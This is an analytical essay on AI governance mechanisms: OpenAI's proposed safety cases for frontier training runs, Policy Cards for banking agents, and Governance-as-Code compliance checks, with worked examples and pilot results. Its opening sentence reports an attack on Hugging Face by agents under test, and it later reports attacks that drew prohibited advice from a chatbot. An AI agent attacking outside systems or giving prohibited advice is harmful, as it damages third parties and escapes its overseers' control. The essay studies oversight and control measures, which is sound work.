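The attack on Hugging Face came from agents under test, so a safety case written just before a model's release would have been too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In these runs, the most advanced models learn from rewards for what they do. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to write safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

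*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, summarises OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it, and monitors it during the run. A member of another team then writes a "dissent report" that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each have a veto. One senior leader is directly responsible for the case, and this counts in that person's performance review. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case.

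Most of this is quite demanding governance process. One rule is closer to a formal criterion because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model: training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. However, this rule tests the staff's response, not the model's behaviour, and it works only if the monitor raises an alert.

In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. This is the company's own account, and the reviewers with a veto are its executives. thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be far better than current practice. That assessment seems fair. The dissent report is probably the most useful part for other organisations, since the bank could easily copy it.

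### Policies and pipelines that machines can check

Software can do some of this work. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that accompanies an AI agent and states what the agent may do, must refuse and must refer to a person. In its retail-banking example, the agent may make a payment of up to £2,000 if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee is not new and a few other conditions hold. It must refer the payment to a person if the risk score is higher, or if the payee is new and the amount is at least £1,000. It must refuse if the identity check failed or the payment matches a sanctions list.

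These rules test outputs, because software applies them to each payment before it goes through. But none of the three covers a £500 payment to a new payee when everything else is in order, because the permission excludes new payees and the duty to refer begins at £1,000. A complete card would need another rule or a default. Mavračić also provides a validator, a program that checks whether a card has the required fields, sensible dates and permitted keywords. A card with this gap could pass, since these checks concern the document's form.

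Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, translate parts of the EU AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks. The checks run in a deployment pipeline, the series of automated steps that software goes through before and after release. Where the Act asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, they calculate a threshold for the share of attacks that the system must withstand:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

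The baseline is the level that the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, later, a harmonised standard. If the provider claims 95 per cent, tolerates a drop of 3 points and has a floor of 90, the threshold is 92 per cent. If it claims 88 per cent, the threshold is the floor of 90. Claiming less therefore lowers the threshold, but never below the floor. People still have to choose the baseline, tolerance and floor, but the pipeline records all three, which lets an outsider dispute them.

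The table sorts the checks in both proposals by what they examine.

| Check | What it examines | Outputs or records? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Cards: rules at run time | Each action before it takes effect | Outputs |
| Policy Cards: audit | Logged actions, compared with the card | Records of outputs |
| Policy Cards: validator | The card's own fields and dates | Records |
| Governance-as-Code: robustness (9 checks) | Responses to attacks, and whether the threshold has a stated justification | Both |
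| Governance-as-Code: output monitoring (5) | Differences in advice between groups, labels on generated content, and transparency records | Both |
| Governance-as-Code: human oversight (7) | Whether risky actions wait for approval, and whether reviewers can keep up | Mostly process |
| Governance-as-Code: risk registry (8) | Whether changes to the system led to a new assessment | Mostly records |
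| Governance-as-Code: data lineage (7) and audit logging (7) | Sources of data, and the completeness of logs | Records |

Only 14 of the 43 checks are in the two groups that mainly concern outputs, and some of those 14 test whether a document exists. A bank that says it passed 40 of the 43 could therefore have failed the three that matter most to its applicants.

Paul and Nandy tried the pipeline on two company systems. One was an advice chatbot that answers 12,000 questions a day. The pipeline found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it flagged. This is evidence that automation saves labour, but it comes from only two systems, and both the problems and the checks reflect the researchers' own reading of the Act.

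Only two of the eight problems came directly from testing the chatbot's answers. In one test, 8 per cent of attacks got it to give prohibited advice. In the other, the advice varied with hints about the customer's age, income or background. The other six problems included missing logs, incomplete data sources and too little human review.

One of those six shows why a record check can be useful. The company rebuilt the chatbot's library of reference documents three times in six weeks without reassessing the system, and the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. A comparison of file hashes caught the first rebuild. Staff could tell from the comparison when to retest the answers, though not whether the answers had got worse.
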